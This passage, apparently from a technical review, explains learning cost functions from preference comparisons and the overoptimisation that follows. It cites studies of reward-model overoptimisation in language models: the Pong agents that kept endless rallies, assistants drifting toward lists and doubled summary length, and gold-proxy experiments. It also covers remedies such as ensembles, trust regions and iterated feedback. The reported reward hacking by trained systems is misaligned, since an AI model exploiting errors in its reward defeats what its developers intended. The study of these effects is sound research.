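Ten sessions would take 450 comparisons, which would be a problem with real people. A consistent respondent could rank ten solutions with about 22 to 25 well-chosen comparisons, rather than the 45 used in each session. The researchers found that consulting the decision-maker too often is unwise, partly because frequent early changes to the preference model can mislead the search. The measure of success also ignores the work of finding the good solution in the final population, which the decision-maker still has to do.

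Li and colleagues also simulated mistaken answers on two of the problems. The simulated decision-maker gave the wrong answer with probability e^(−κδ), where δ is the true gap between the two solutions and κ is a measure of skill. The NSGA-II version was hardly affected, which they attribute to its search relying less on preferences. But the formula is an odd model of human error, because the answers become almost always wrong as the gap approaches zero, whereas a person who cannot tell two solutions apart would be wrong about half the time. For κ = 10 and a gap of 0.05, the formula gives a wrong answer 61% of the time.

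Li and colleagues suggested choosing questions more carefully and making the learned preferences easier to understand. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) do both in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*. Their method selects informative comparisons and learns a tree-based model from them, which helps determine which solutions survive in NSGA-II and its successor NSGA-III. They argue that people must be able to inspect the models used for decisions in fields such as health care and defence. In a case study of a real engineering problem, the tree showed which objectives drove the decision-maker's preferences.

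### Searching a catalogue of molecules

When the feasible solutions are items in a catalogue, a program can score them one by one, so the cost function can have any form. However, measuring each item's features may be slow. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*. Chemists looking for a new drug want a molecule that binds strongly to a target protein, but they also care about properties such as toxicity and how long the molecule stays in the body. Estimating how strongly a molecule binds requires a *docking* program, which simulates how the molecule fits into the protein and is slow to run on a large catalogue.

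The researchers searched a catalogue of 100,000 molecules for drugs that act on two proteins, EGFR, which several cancer drugs block, and DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. The search began with a random 1% of the catalogue and added 0.5% in each of ten rounds, so it examined 6%. One Gaussian process predicted binding strength from a molecule's structure. Another used the Bradley–Terry model to learn the chemist's utility from comparisons, based on four properties for EGFR and five for DRD2. The program combined the two to choose which molecules to examine next, and drew the pairs for the chemist at random from the most promising ones. The researchers then counted how many known drugs or late-stage candidates the search had found, out of 37 for EGFR and 58 for DRD2.

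A real chemist made 200 comparisons per round. A full run took 2,200 comparisons and about ten hours, or roughly 16 seconds per comparison.

For EGFR, the search found about 42% of the 37 known drugs, compared with 22% for the best search that used binding strength alone. A random 6% of the catalogue would contain about two of the 37. For DRD2, the search found 37 of the 58 known drugs (the paper's conclusion gives 36 of 57), most of them within the first 1,200 molecules. At that point, the search based on binding strength had found none.

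Even with good preferences, the search did poorly when the binding estimates were poor. It found 42% of the EGFR drugs using estimates from Vina, an established physics-based docking program, but only about 10% using estimates from Chai-1, a much slower neural network.

The chemist's preferences also seem to have been too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. On held-out EGFR comparisons, the Gaussian process was right 80% of the time, while a linear model of the individual properties was right 61% of the time. Adding combinations of up to four properties raised the linear model's accuracy to 74%. Chemists may prefer intermediate values of a property such as molecular weight, which a weighted sum cannot represent. In the heart transplant study, by contrast, weighted sums predicted about 80% of people's clear preferences, perhaps because more years of life and shorter distances are always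 better.

The main comparison does not isolate the value of the chemist's answers, because the preference-based search also used several properties that the other search ignored. The researchers chose these properties for their relevance to each target, and checked that known drugs differed from other molecules on them. The study did not test a fixed formula using the same properties, which might have done equally well without ten hours of questions. The chemist also saw the molecules' structures and could have recognised some of the known drugs. The results come from one chemist, with two runs for EGFR and one for DRD2, so they do not show how much the outcome would vary with another chemist or random start.

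## When optimisation exploits errors in the learned cost

A solution can have a low learned cost because it is good, or because the model underestimates its true cost. A solver minimises only the learned cost, so it tends to select both kinds of solution. The model is therefore likely to underestimate the true cost of the solution the solver returns, even if the model's errors average zero over all solutions.

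### Selection and disappointment

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option that looks best should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose a pool contains equally good rosters, and each learned cost equals the true cost plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. With 10 rosters, the lowest learned cost is about 1.5s too low on average. With 100 it is about 2.5s too low, and with 1,000 about 3.2s. For large pools of n rosters, the average underestimate approaches s√(2 log n), which grows slowly but without limit. If a solver could choose among 10⁶⁰ rosters with independent errors, the underestimate would be about 16s. Similar rosters tend to have similar errors, so the real underestimate is smaller.

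The effect does not depend on normally distributed errors. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the lowest estimate is never higher than the lowest of the average estimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses this to show that the estimated cost of an optimised decision is typically too low. Expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their original figures.

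If all the rosters are equally good, the planner is disappointed by the chosen one but loses nothing by choosing it. The harm comes when errors are larger for some solutions than for others. Suppose a ward's familiar rosters have a true cost of 8 and an error of 0.2, and its unfamiliar ones have a true cost of 10 and an error of 2.

| Rosters of each kind | Chance of choosing an unfamiliar one | Average learned cost of the choice | Average true cost of the choice |
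|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 73% | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

A wider search lowers the learned cost of the chosen roster and raises its true cost. This is an example of *overoptimisation*, in which the learned cost keeps falling while the true cost stops falling or starts to rise.

Errors in a learned cost are usually larger for solutions unlike those in the training data. If the learned cost gives an hour of overtime a weight of 0.4 when the true weight is 0.5, it underestimates the cost of a roster with 4 hours of overtime by 0.4 and one with 40 hours by 4. Because the weight is too low, the solver also favours rosters with more overtime, where the error is largest.

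### A reassuring bound and why it seldom applies

If the error is small everywhere, none of this matters much. Write c for the true cost and ĉ for the learned cost, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every feasible solution. Let x* be the truly best solution and x̂ the one with the lowest learned cost. Then

c(x̂) ≤ ĉ(x̂) + ε ≤ ĉ(x*) + ε ≤ c(x*) + 2ε.

The first and third steps use the limit on the error, and the second holds because x̂ has the lowest learned cost, so the regret is at most 2ε. In the ward example, an error of at most 0.5 everywhere would mean a regret of at most 1, equivalent to two hours of overtime. If the solver stops early with a learned cost up to δ above the minimum, the limit becomes 2ε + δ. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives the limit in this form and points out that a faster search can reduce δ but not ε.

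Tests on held-out comparisons measure a learned cost's average performance on the kinds of solution that people compared, so they can't show that it is accurate everywhere. The average error can be small even when the largest error is huge. Suppose a learned cost is exact for 9,999 rosters and 20 too low for one other. The average error is 0.002, and only one random pair in 5,000 includes the misjudged roster. The solver will still choose that roster unless its true cost is more than 20 above that of the best one.

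Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training can recover the right preferences from unlimited data, but only for pairs like those in the data. People mostly compare typical solutions, and an optimum is unusual almost by definition. In the spring-and-mass study, even random weights ordered most pairs correctly but controlled the system badly.

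Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* that learned cost functions with similar accuracy on held-out data can still rank different options best. They studied *reward models*, which score a language model's replies and are learned cost functions with the sign reversed. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, varying only the random starting point and the order or sample of the data. Within each group of 25, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. But on both tasks that used human comparisons, two reward models with different *pretraining*, the initial training on general text, gave their highest scores to different replies out of 16 more than half the time.

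### Endless rallies in Pong

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, in which programs learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusted the program's behaviour to increase that reward. As the behaviour changed, the researchers collected comparisons of new clips. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons made by people were enough to nearly match training on the true reward.

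A separate test used only comparisons from the program's early behaviour, all collected at the start and answered according to the game's true score. The resulting rewards captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

A program that plays badly produces many clips of missed balls and few of well-placed winning shots. A reward learned from these clips can rank them well but provide little information about how to win. Once the program stops missing, its behaviour is outside the range the comparisons covered.

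### The gold-standard experiments

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage, and getting it from people would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model's replies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

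The researchers optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n replies and the program returns the one with the highest proxy score, much as a planner might choose the lowest-cost roster from a pool. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both methods, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of replies had moved from the original. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000.

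The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 replies. Under the second formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

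Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. That threshold should not apply to fitting five weights to known features of a roster, because a reward model for text must also learn which features matter.

Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of error could explain the fall. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normal, with variances σ² and s². On average, a fraction σ²/(σ² + s²) of any gain in proxy score is then real. If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, really 2 points better. With errors of this kind, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Since it did fall, they attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the training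 data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already too long.

People sometimes prefer a solution that merely looks good. The experiments leave out this source of error because a gold model labels the pairs by its own score.

### How much optimisation the data can support

*Direct alignment* methods adjust a language model to fit comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimisation persists in direct alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback and methods that select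 among finished replies.

What has changed is that theory now links the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple model in which each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and nothing distinguishes the remaining replies from the average. The most anyone can gain is therefore roughly the expected best of 2M normal draws, which is the calculation from the start of this section again. The KL divergence K sets a separate limit, so the gain over an average reply is at most

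σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M)).

K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Beyond that point, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation, and continuing may do harm. In best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the benefit of more data grows slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

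The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 8,192 replies per request. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score across different amounts of data, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than the √(log M) curve when the labels were noisy. The evidence that the peak score grows very slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Finding the peaks also required the gold scores, which a planner does not have.

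The theory is probably too pessimistic for a roster with a few known features, because it assumes that learning about one reply reveals nothing about another. With rosters, each answer about overtime and weekends helps estimate the cost of every roster.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, looked at the effect of the error itself. Suppose a program balances the learned cost against the KL divergence from an original distribution p₀, with λ as the weight on the divergence. The best distribution is then proportional to

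p₀(x) e^(−ĉ(x)/λ).

Underestimating a solution's cost by 2 multiplies that solution's relative probability by 7.4 when λ = 1 and by 55 when λ = 0.5. The researchers prove that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. As λ approaches zero, the program almost always chooses the solution with the lowest learned cost, as an exact solver does.

### Fresh comparisons at the current optimum

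The most direct remedy is to alternate between solving and asking for preferences, as described earlier, so that people judge each solution the solver finds. If the learned cost penalises overtime too little, the solver returns a roster with a lot of overtime, and the head nurse prefers one she already trusts. When the cost is a weighted sum, the logistic update is proportional to the difference between the two rosters' features, so her answer corrects the weight on overtime more than an answer about two similar rosters would.

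The Pong result and a simple calculation by Gao and colleagues both support this approach. If α and β stay the same, dividing the optimisation into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds βd log k to the final gold score. Four rounds add 1.4βd, and another four add only 0.7βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, again using a gold model in place of people to compare replies to 1,000 instructions in each round. Under heavy optimisation (a KL divergence above about 200), the gold score fell below zero after one round but stayed positive after four. The gains flattened after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

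Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting from the original language model in every round was also safest, because a model that had already overoptimised was hard to repair. A planner who uses local search should likewise keep the old answers and restart from a trusted roster. The restart is unnecessary with an exact solver, because its result does not depend on where it starts.

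Collecting comparisons takes respondents' time. As the solutions improve, they also become closer in quality, which makes the comparisons less reliable. If the cost function lacks a feature that people care about, no number of answers can give it a weight.

### Penalising disagreement

If several cost functions fit the answers about equally well, their disagreement about a solution is a warning. Earlier, such an ensemble helped to choose questions. It can also make the solver cautious, by replacing the average cost with one of these:

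worst case: the largest of ĉ₁(x), …, ĉₘ(x)
variance penalty: average of ĉᵢ(x) + γ × variance of ĉᵢ(x)

Suppose three cost functions give roster P costs of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and roster Q costs of 3, 4 and 7. Q has the lower average cost, at 4.7 against 5.1, but P has the lower worst-case cost, at 5.2 against 7. With γ = 0.5, P also has the lower variance-penalised cost, at 5.1 against 6.1.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules with ensembles of five, using a gold model as the respondent and adding noise in some tests by reversing 25% of its answers. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 replies, neither rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging the five scores did when the answers were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with it. In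 reinforcement learning, both rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people, though AI models judged the results, and reached a less encouraging conclusion, even though ensembles did help. On a summarising task, when a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the original system's summary 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and to 90% for five with different pretraining.

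But all five models could make the same mistake. In one assistant's training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies contained them. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. A penalty on disagreement cannot prevent such errors, because the models agree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory also implies that a large enough ensemble removes the loss if the models' errors are unbiased, but not if the models share them.

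Shared errors are just as likely with weighted sums. If 25 weighted sums all lack a term for early shifts that follow late ones, none of them penalises such changes. Adding models with different features or forms protects against this better than adding another set of weights.

The worst-case rule also requires the models' costs to have a common zero. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to each model's costs, and these constants would otherwise affect which model gives the largest cost. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards zero. A planner can instead choose one reference roster and subtract each model's cost for it from all of that model's costs.

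Both rules are easy to solve for weighted sums. The worst case needs one extra variable t, which the solver minimises subject to t ≥ ĉᵢ(x) for every i, and the variance penalty adds a convex quadratic term. But five ReLU networks need about five times as many binary variables as one. With language models, ensembles take extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates the uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

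### Staying near known solutions

A planner can also stop the solver from moving far from solutions that people have seen. This is called a *trust region*. If x⁰ is a trusted roster and every variable is 0 or 1, the rule

(shifts in x but not in x⁰) + (shifts in x⁰ but not in x) ≤ k

is linear, so it fits into an ordinary integer program. Moving one nurse from Monday to Tuesday counts as two changes.

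The KL penalty plays the same role for language models, and the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited the damage but did not improve the score at any given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. In the noisy tests by Coste and colleagues, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large as an ensemble did to prevent overoptimisation, and the single model's final result was clearly worse.

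A trust region restricts rosters by their distance from x⁰, which is only a rough guide to error in the learned cost. A small change can be harmful, and a very different roster can be good in ways that the comparisons clearly support, so a trust region works best alongside another remedy. The planner can start with a small k, ask people whether they prefer the result to x⁰ and, if they do, make it the new centre.

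Choosing the best of a varied pool also keeps the result close to known solutions, and it may sacrifice little reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain in reward, while three standard training methods fell well short.

### Conservative training

Caution can also be part of the training. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a model to expect the worst of designs that look suspiciously good. In terms of cost, each round of training has three steps:

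1. Start from known designs and follow the slope of the current learned cost downhill for 50 steps.
2. Raise the learned cost of the designs this reaches, and lower that of the known designs.
3. Keep the learned cost close to the measured values of the known designs.

The final optimisation also takes 50 steps from a known design, so it stays in the region where the model was trained to give cautious estimates. A setting α controls the strength of step 2. The method gives no protection if α is too small, and the optimiser never leaves the known designs if α is too large. On seven tasks, including designing proteins, robots and superconducting materials, the method was best on four and 16% better overall than the best earlier method.

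These models learned from measured values, but nobody can measure the true cost of a roster. With comparisons, step 3 would have to use the logistic loss, and step 2 would amount to assuming that people prefer known rosters to the solver's. That assumption is sometimes wrong, and training would then penalise a real improvement. For a roster, step 1 would also require running a solver or local search many times during training. Asking a head nurse about the solver's roster gives better information than assuming her answer, so conservative training makes most sense when further questions are impossible.

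### Simpler cost functions

A weighted sum has few parameters, and its errors follow a pattern that people can check. A planner can read the weights, notice that the weight on overtime seems too low, and forbid negative weights. A large network can have an isolated error in an unusual part of the feasible set, where nobody would think to look.

Experiments with language models seem to suggest the opposite, but their results may not carry over to roster models. The larger proxies in Gao and colleagues' study were harder to exploit, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. However, even the smallest proxy in Gao and colleagues' study had 3 million parameters and had to learn from text what makes a good reply, while a roster model usually starts with features that people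 have chosen for their relevance.

The language-model results are still a reason to worry about missing features, because using only a few features is a safeguard only if they are the right ones. If a cost function leaves out an important feature, it will rely on whatever is correlated with that feature in the comparisons, and the solver may break the correlation. Suppose rosters with little overtime have also tended to be fair. A cost function without a fairness term may then give overtime too much weight, and the solver can lower the cost by cutting overtime unfairly.

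### Hard constraints

When the planner knows in advance what must not be sacrificed, a constraint is the most reliable protection, because it holds even where the learned cost is wrong. In the hospital model, for example, a cap on total travel would limit the damage from changes that the learned cost does not capture.

A length limit would also have stopped the summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment from becoming twice as long, although they did not test one. The summaries might not have been better, because optimisation could have exploited a different error instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a weaker measure, a correction for length in the training objective. The correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

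Constraints also have drawbacks. Somebody has to choose each limit, which brings back some of the difficulty that comparisons were meant to avoid, and too many strict limits can leave no feasible roster. A solver will also go right up to a limit if doing so lowers the learned cost. If the cap is two broken weekends per nurse and the learned cost penalises them too lightly, every nurse may get two, so the limit should be a level that the ward could accept for everyone at once.

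## Testing whether the learned objective gives better solutions

Learning a cost function is meant to produce solutions that people prefer to their current ones. Only asking people to compare the two directly can confirm that it does, which requires finished solutions and respondents' time. Less demanding tests are worth running first, because they can rule out a bad cost function before anyone has to judge its solutions.

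### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Comparisons left out of training | Errors on solutions unlike those people compared |
| Accuracy on close pairs near the optimum | New comparisons of the solver's best solutions | Good solutions that the solver never proposed |
| Regret under a known cost | Simulated respondents | Differences between real people and the simulation |
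| Blind comparison with the existing solution | Real people and finished solutions | Problems that appear only in use |

Held-out accuracy shows whether the learned cost predicts new answers. A score near 50% means it does not, but a high score is harder to interpret because many pairs are easy. Suppose one roster is so much better in 80 of 100 test pairs that almost any sensible weights put it first, and the other 20 pairs are close. A cost function that ranks the easy pairs correctly but does no better than chance on the close ones, which matter most for optimisation, still scores 90% on average.

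Reporting accuracy separately for easy and close pairs exposes this problem. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from camera images, reports accuracy by the size of the true difference in reward. A planner does not know the true differences, but can ask several people to compare the same pair and treat a split vote as a sign that the pair is close.

To test the learned cost near the optimum, the planner runs the solver with it and collects the best roster and several others that cost almost as little. The planner adds the roster now in use and the best rosters under other cost functions that fit the answers about equally well. Respondents then compare these rosters in pairs. Accuracy will be lower than on random pairs, partly because respondents are less reliable when the rosters are close. For example, with a true cost gap of 0.5, even a perfect cost function would predict only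 62% of the answers correctly.

Repeated questions show how much accuracy is possible. If people give the same answer both times to a share a of the repeated questions, the expected accuracy of any cost function on those questions is at most

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 68%, for example, limits accuracy to 80%. The formula assumes that people do not remember their first answer.

With simulated respondents, a researcher knows the true cost and can measure regret. The size of the regret depends on the units of the cost, so it helps to compare it with the largest possible improvement. If the existing roster has a true cost of 9, the best possible roster 5, and the roster found using the learned cost 6, the regret is 1 and the learned cost has achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement. This test covers the whole process, including the solver's tendency to select solutions whose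 cost the model underestimates. However, simulated respondents often follow the same assumptions as the model, which weakens the test.

*CRED* (2026), a study of how to choose questions about robot behaviour, gave 25 participants instructions that defined the robot's objective, such as that it could cross grass but might use energy less efficiently there. The study then measured how closely the rewards learned from their answers matched that objective. These answers can contain real human mistakes, but the participants were applying somebody else's preferences.

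In a blind comparison, respondents see the optimised and existing solutions to the same problem in the same format and in random order, without knowing which is which. Nurses may recognise a roster they have worked, so the planner should change the names and dates. In a similar test in the Sudoku study described earlier, participants chose between learned explanations and the shortest ones.

### How many blind comparisons are enough

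Suppose respondents prefer the optimised roster in 35 of 50 comparisons, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 81%. It comes from Wilson's formula,

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.7, n = 50 and z = 1.96. This is good evidence that respondents prefer the optimised rosters more often than not, but it leaves open whether the advantage is slight or large. Fewer than 33 wins in 50 would not rule out an even split at the usual 5% level.

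Detecting a smaller advantage takes far more comparisons. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is not 50%.

| True rate of preferring the optimised solution | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

These figures assume the answers are independent. Fifty answers from five people contain less information than fifty from fifty people, because each person's tastes affect all their answers. The planner should also fix the number of comparisons in advance, because stopping as soon as the optimised roster is ahead would make chance results look like real ones.

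### Three masses joined by springs

Krupa and colleagues measured both the accuracy of learned costs and the quality of the resulting decisions, so their study shows how well accuracy predicts decision quality. They learned the objective of a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead and replans after every step. Engineers find it hard to set the weights in such an objective because they can't easily foresee how changing one weight will alter the system's behaviour.

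The controller had to bring three masses, joined by springs, to rest at their target positions by pushing on the outer two. Its cost was a quadratic function of the positions, speeds and forces, with 24 adjustable parameters. In the first task, the true cost had the same form, so the learned cost could match it exactly. The simulated respondent never made a mistake.

The researchers trained on between 20 and 1,000 random pairs from their 50 trajectories, and measured accuracy on 500 test pairs. They then ran each controller from 200 random starting positions for 30 time steps. The true costs in the table are relative to the average for a controller with the true weights.

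| Source of the weights | Test accuracy | Average true cost | Highest true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | – | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| Random | 82.6% | 1.83 | 10.53 |
| 20 pairs | 92.0% | 1.36 | 5.49 |
| 60 pairs | 94.8% | 1.11 | 4.60 |
| 100 pairs | 95.0% | 1.23 | 5.19 |
| 400 pairs | 99.4% | 1.04 | 4.54 |
| 1,000 pairs | 99.8% | 1.01 | 4.40 |

Accuracy is a useful guide to control performance over the whole range, since the most accurate cost functions also gave the best control. But the right baseline for accuracy is the 82.6% that random weights reached, not 50%.

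Accuracy is also too coarse to separate similar models. The cost function learned from 100 pairs ordered only one more test pair correctly than the one learned from 60 (0.2 percentage points). Yet its solutions had an average true cost 23% above that of solutions found with the true weights, compared with 11% for the 60-pair function. The 60-pair function achieved 87% of the possible improvement over random weights, and the 100-pair function achieved 72%. The 100-pair function also misordered two of its own training pairs, although weights that fit all of them existed, so training had evidently stopped without finding such weights.

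The cost learned from 1,000 pairs gave a slightly lower worst case than the true weights. This is possible because the controller minimised the cost over a short horizon, while the researchers measured it over all 30 steps.

In the second task, the simulated respondent preferred whichever trajectory brought the masses close to their targets sooner and kept them there. If two trajectories took equally long, it preferred the one with the smaller peak force. A quadratic cost can only approximate this preference. The researchers removed the limits on force so that the controllers could settle the masses faster.

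| Source of the weights | Test accuracy | Median settling time (steps) | Longest settling time | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 pairs | 90.6% | 16 | Over 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 pairs | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 400 pairs | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 pairs | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

Training on 20 pairs raised accuracy by seven points, but the masses settled more slowly than with random weights, and in at least one simulation they had not settled after 30 steps. Choosing by accuracy alone would have given a worse controller. The cost learned from 400 pairs was also slightly more accurate than the one learned from 1,000, but its longest settling time was 17 steps, compared with 11.

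Small samples were not always this harmful. When the researchers dropped the rule about peak force, the controller trained on 20 pairs had the same median settling time as random weights, and its longest settling time was shorter. With 1,000 pairs, the median fell to 5 steps, but the average peak force rose to 6.38, about twelve times as high as with random weights. This counted as a success because the simulated respondent's preferences did not depend on force, but an engineer might well reject such a controller.

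The accuracy figures are somewhat too high. For each training set, the researchers trained 20 cost functions from different random starting weights and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test pairs. If all 20 were really 95% accurate and their errors on the 500 pairs were independent, the best would score about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all 20 were tested on the same pairs. The selection also used the answers to those 500 pairs, so the cost function "learned from 20 pairs" depended on 520.

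Many of the test pairs may also have appeared in the training set. The paper's description suggests that both sets came from the same 50 trajectories, which give only 1,225 different pairs, and the training set contained 1,000.

In a later study, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), the same group (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues) changed the design to pair only trajectories with the same starting state, which avoids the easy pairs described earlier. They tested two ways of choosing which pairs to ask about and compared the resulting controllers, each trained on 40 comparisons, with one trained on 300.

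Over 200 starting states, the simulated respondent preferred the first 40-comparison controller 101 times. The 95% interval for its win rate is 44% to 57%, so the two controllers were about equally good. The second won 98 times, although its average settling time was longer (9.6 steps against 8.9). In 61 of those wins, both controllers took equally long to settle and the second used less force. Comparing only average settling times would have made the second look worse than it was by the respondent's standard.

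The figure of forty comparisons underestimates how many a real person would have to answer. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained two cost functions and kept the one whose controller had the better worst-case settling time in ten simulations. They acknowledge that in practice the person would have to say which of the two controllers they preferred.

### Accuracy and results in language models

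Developers of language models face the same problem when they choose a reward model, and they have far more data on it. They usually compare reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of requests with good and bad replies. Researchers have checked in several studies whether the more accurate models lead to better replies.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. It treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how much of the possible improvement the other nine delivered. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark of 1,865 requests, most with one good reply and three bad ones. It then used each model to pick the best of 16 replies on seven other sets of tasks. *PRMB* (2026) ran a similar check on counselling dialogues, measuring quality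 by how closely the wording of the chosen replies matched that of human counsellors.

Other studies looked at language models after reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

| Study | Correlation of accuracy with results when picking the best reply | Correlation with results after training |
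|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | No overall figure |
| *PRMB* | 0.70 | – |
| *R-Align* | – | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | – | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Accuracy predicts results fairly well when a reward model only picks from finished replies, and less well when the model guides training. The *R-Align* figure probably understates the relationship, because all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range. On the same benchmark, a stricter score that also checked the models' reasons had a correlation of 0.95.

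Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models to train a language model that initially scored 54.1. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all raised the language model's score to around 60, so differences in accuracy within that range hardly mattered. Three with benchmark scores of 42 or less gave worse results, and one of them lowered the language model's score to 38. But a reward model with a benchmark score of 72.9 raised it only to 54.5, while one with 55.6 raised it to 60.7, the best result. The 72.9 model was the best of the 17 at picking finished replies, but it was built on a different language model from the one being trained. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

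One reason is that benchmarks often test a reward model on replies unlike those it will have to score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of replies from the language model itself and replies from elsewhere. The one trained only on outside replies was 76% accurate on outside replies but 59% accurate on the language model's own. The one trained only on the language model's own replies was 63% accurate on outside replies and 66% accurate on the language model's own. A benchmark of outside replies would therefore favour the first reward model, although it is less accurate on the replies it will have to score. A planner would make the same mistake by testing a learned cost only on old rosters when it will be used to rank the solver's new ones.

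Razin and colleagues found a second reason, which is that the differences in reward can be too small. They constructed a reward model that ranked every reply correctly but gave likely replies almost the same score. Training with it improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models, because reinforcement learning follows the slope of the reward, which was nearly flat. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow.

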